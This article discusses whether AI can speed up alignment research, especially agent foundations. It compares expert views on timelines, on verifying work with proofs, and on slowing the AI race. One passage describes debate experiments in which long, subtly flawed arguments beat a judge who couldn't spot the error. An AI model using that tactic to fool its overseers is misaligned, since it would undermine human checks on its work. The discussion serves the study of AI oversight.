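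Asking a second AI to criticise the first may not be enough either. In the interview, Irving describes experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Debaters found they could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake, because their opponents couldn't find it. An opponent might say the argument looked suspicious, but the debater could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. Lean solves this problem for proofs, but not for arguments about definitions.

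Resolution aims to catch mistakes by going back and forth between theory and experiments, so that both have to support a result. This is sensible for theories about how language models learn, which researchers can test on small models. It will help less with the parts of agent foundations that make few predictions about existing systems.

Physics has recovered from many wrong ideas because later experiments exposed them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's work persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research may not be able to recover in this way. If people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe and release it, they may not be able to correct the mistake.

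### Where the positions part

Irving, Gillen, Africa and Yudkowsky all take AI's progress on precise technical tasks seriously, but they differ more on how soon AI will become good at the rest of research. Irving expects skills without a definite test to lag behind by less than a few years. He argues that AI companies can see what their customers are trying to do, then buy or generate training data for tasks slightly beyond those they can already test. In March 2026, Africa thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement about definitions within 18 months.

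The evidence on this is poor. *Alignment is not solved* reports that its author's team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. That supports Africa's view, but the models have improved a great deal since. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that success at fixing measurable faults in language models may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Irving says he would like a graph of how quickly models are improving at tasks without a definite test, but doesn't know of one.

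The speedup also depends on how hard the missing definitions are to find. Irving thinks some may be fairly easy, because very few strong theorists have looked for them, and that finding a good one might take six months or a year. This is most convincing for new subjects, such as the personalities that language models adopt, which researchers have studied for only a year or two. It's less convincing for corrigibility, since capable people have worked on it for over a decade without finding an accepted definition. But there were never many of them, so they could still have missed an easy one.

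The remaining disagreement is about time. If Yudkowsky is right, AI will also speed up capabilities research, because companies can measure whether a new model is better, and agent foundations could then advance faster than before but still fall further behind. Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the difficulty of evaluating research can slow down capabilities work too, which offers some comfort.

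Suppose agent foundations needs ten more years of work at its present pace. With proofs a hundred times faster, this would take about two years if *p* is 0.8 and seven if *p* is 0.3. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years. By then, the researchers might just finish if *p* is 0.8, but they would complete only about a third of the work if *p* is 0.3, and instant proofs would barely change that. Delaying superintelligence by five years would give them enough time. Irving also wants AI companies to slow down, and when Reed asked how soon, he said "Now". If *p* is low, Gillen is right to put slowing the race ahead of his own research, even if AI can soon prove every theorem his team can state.
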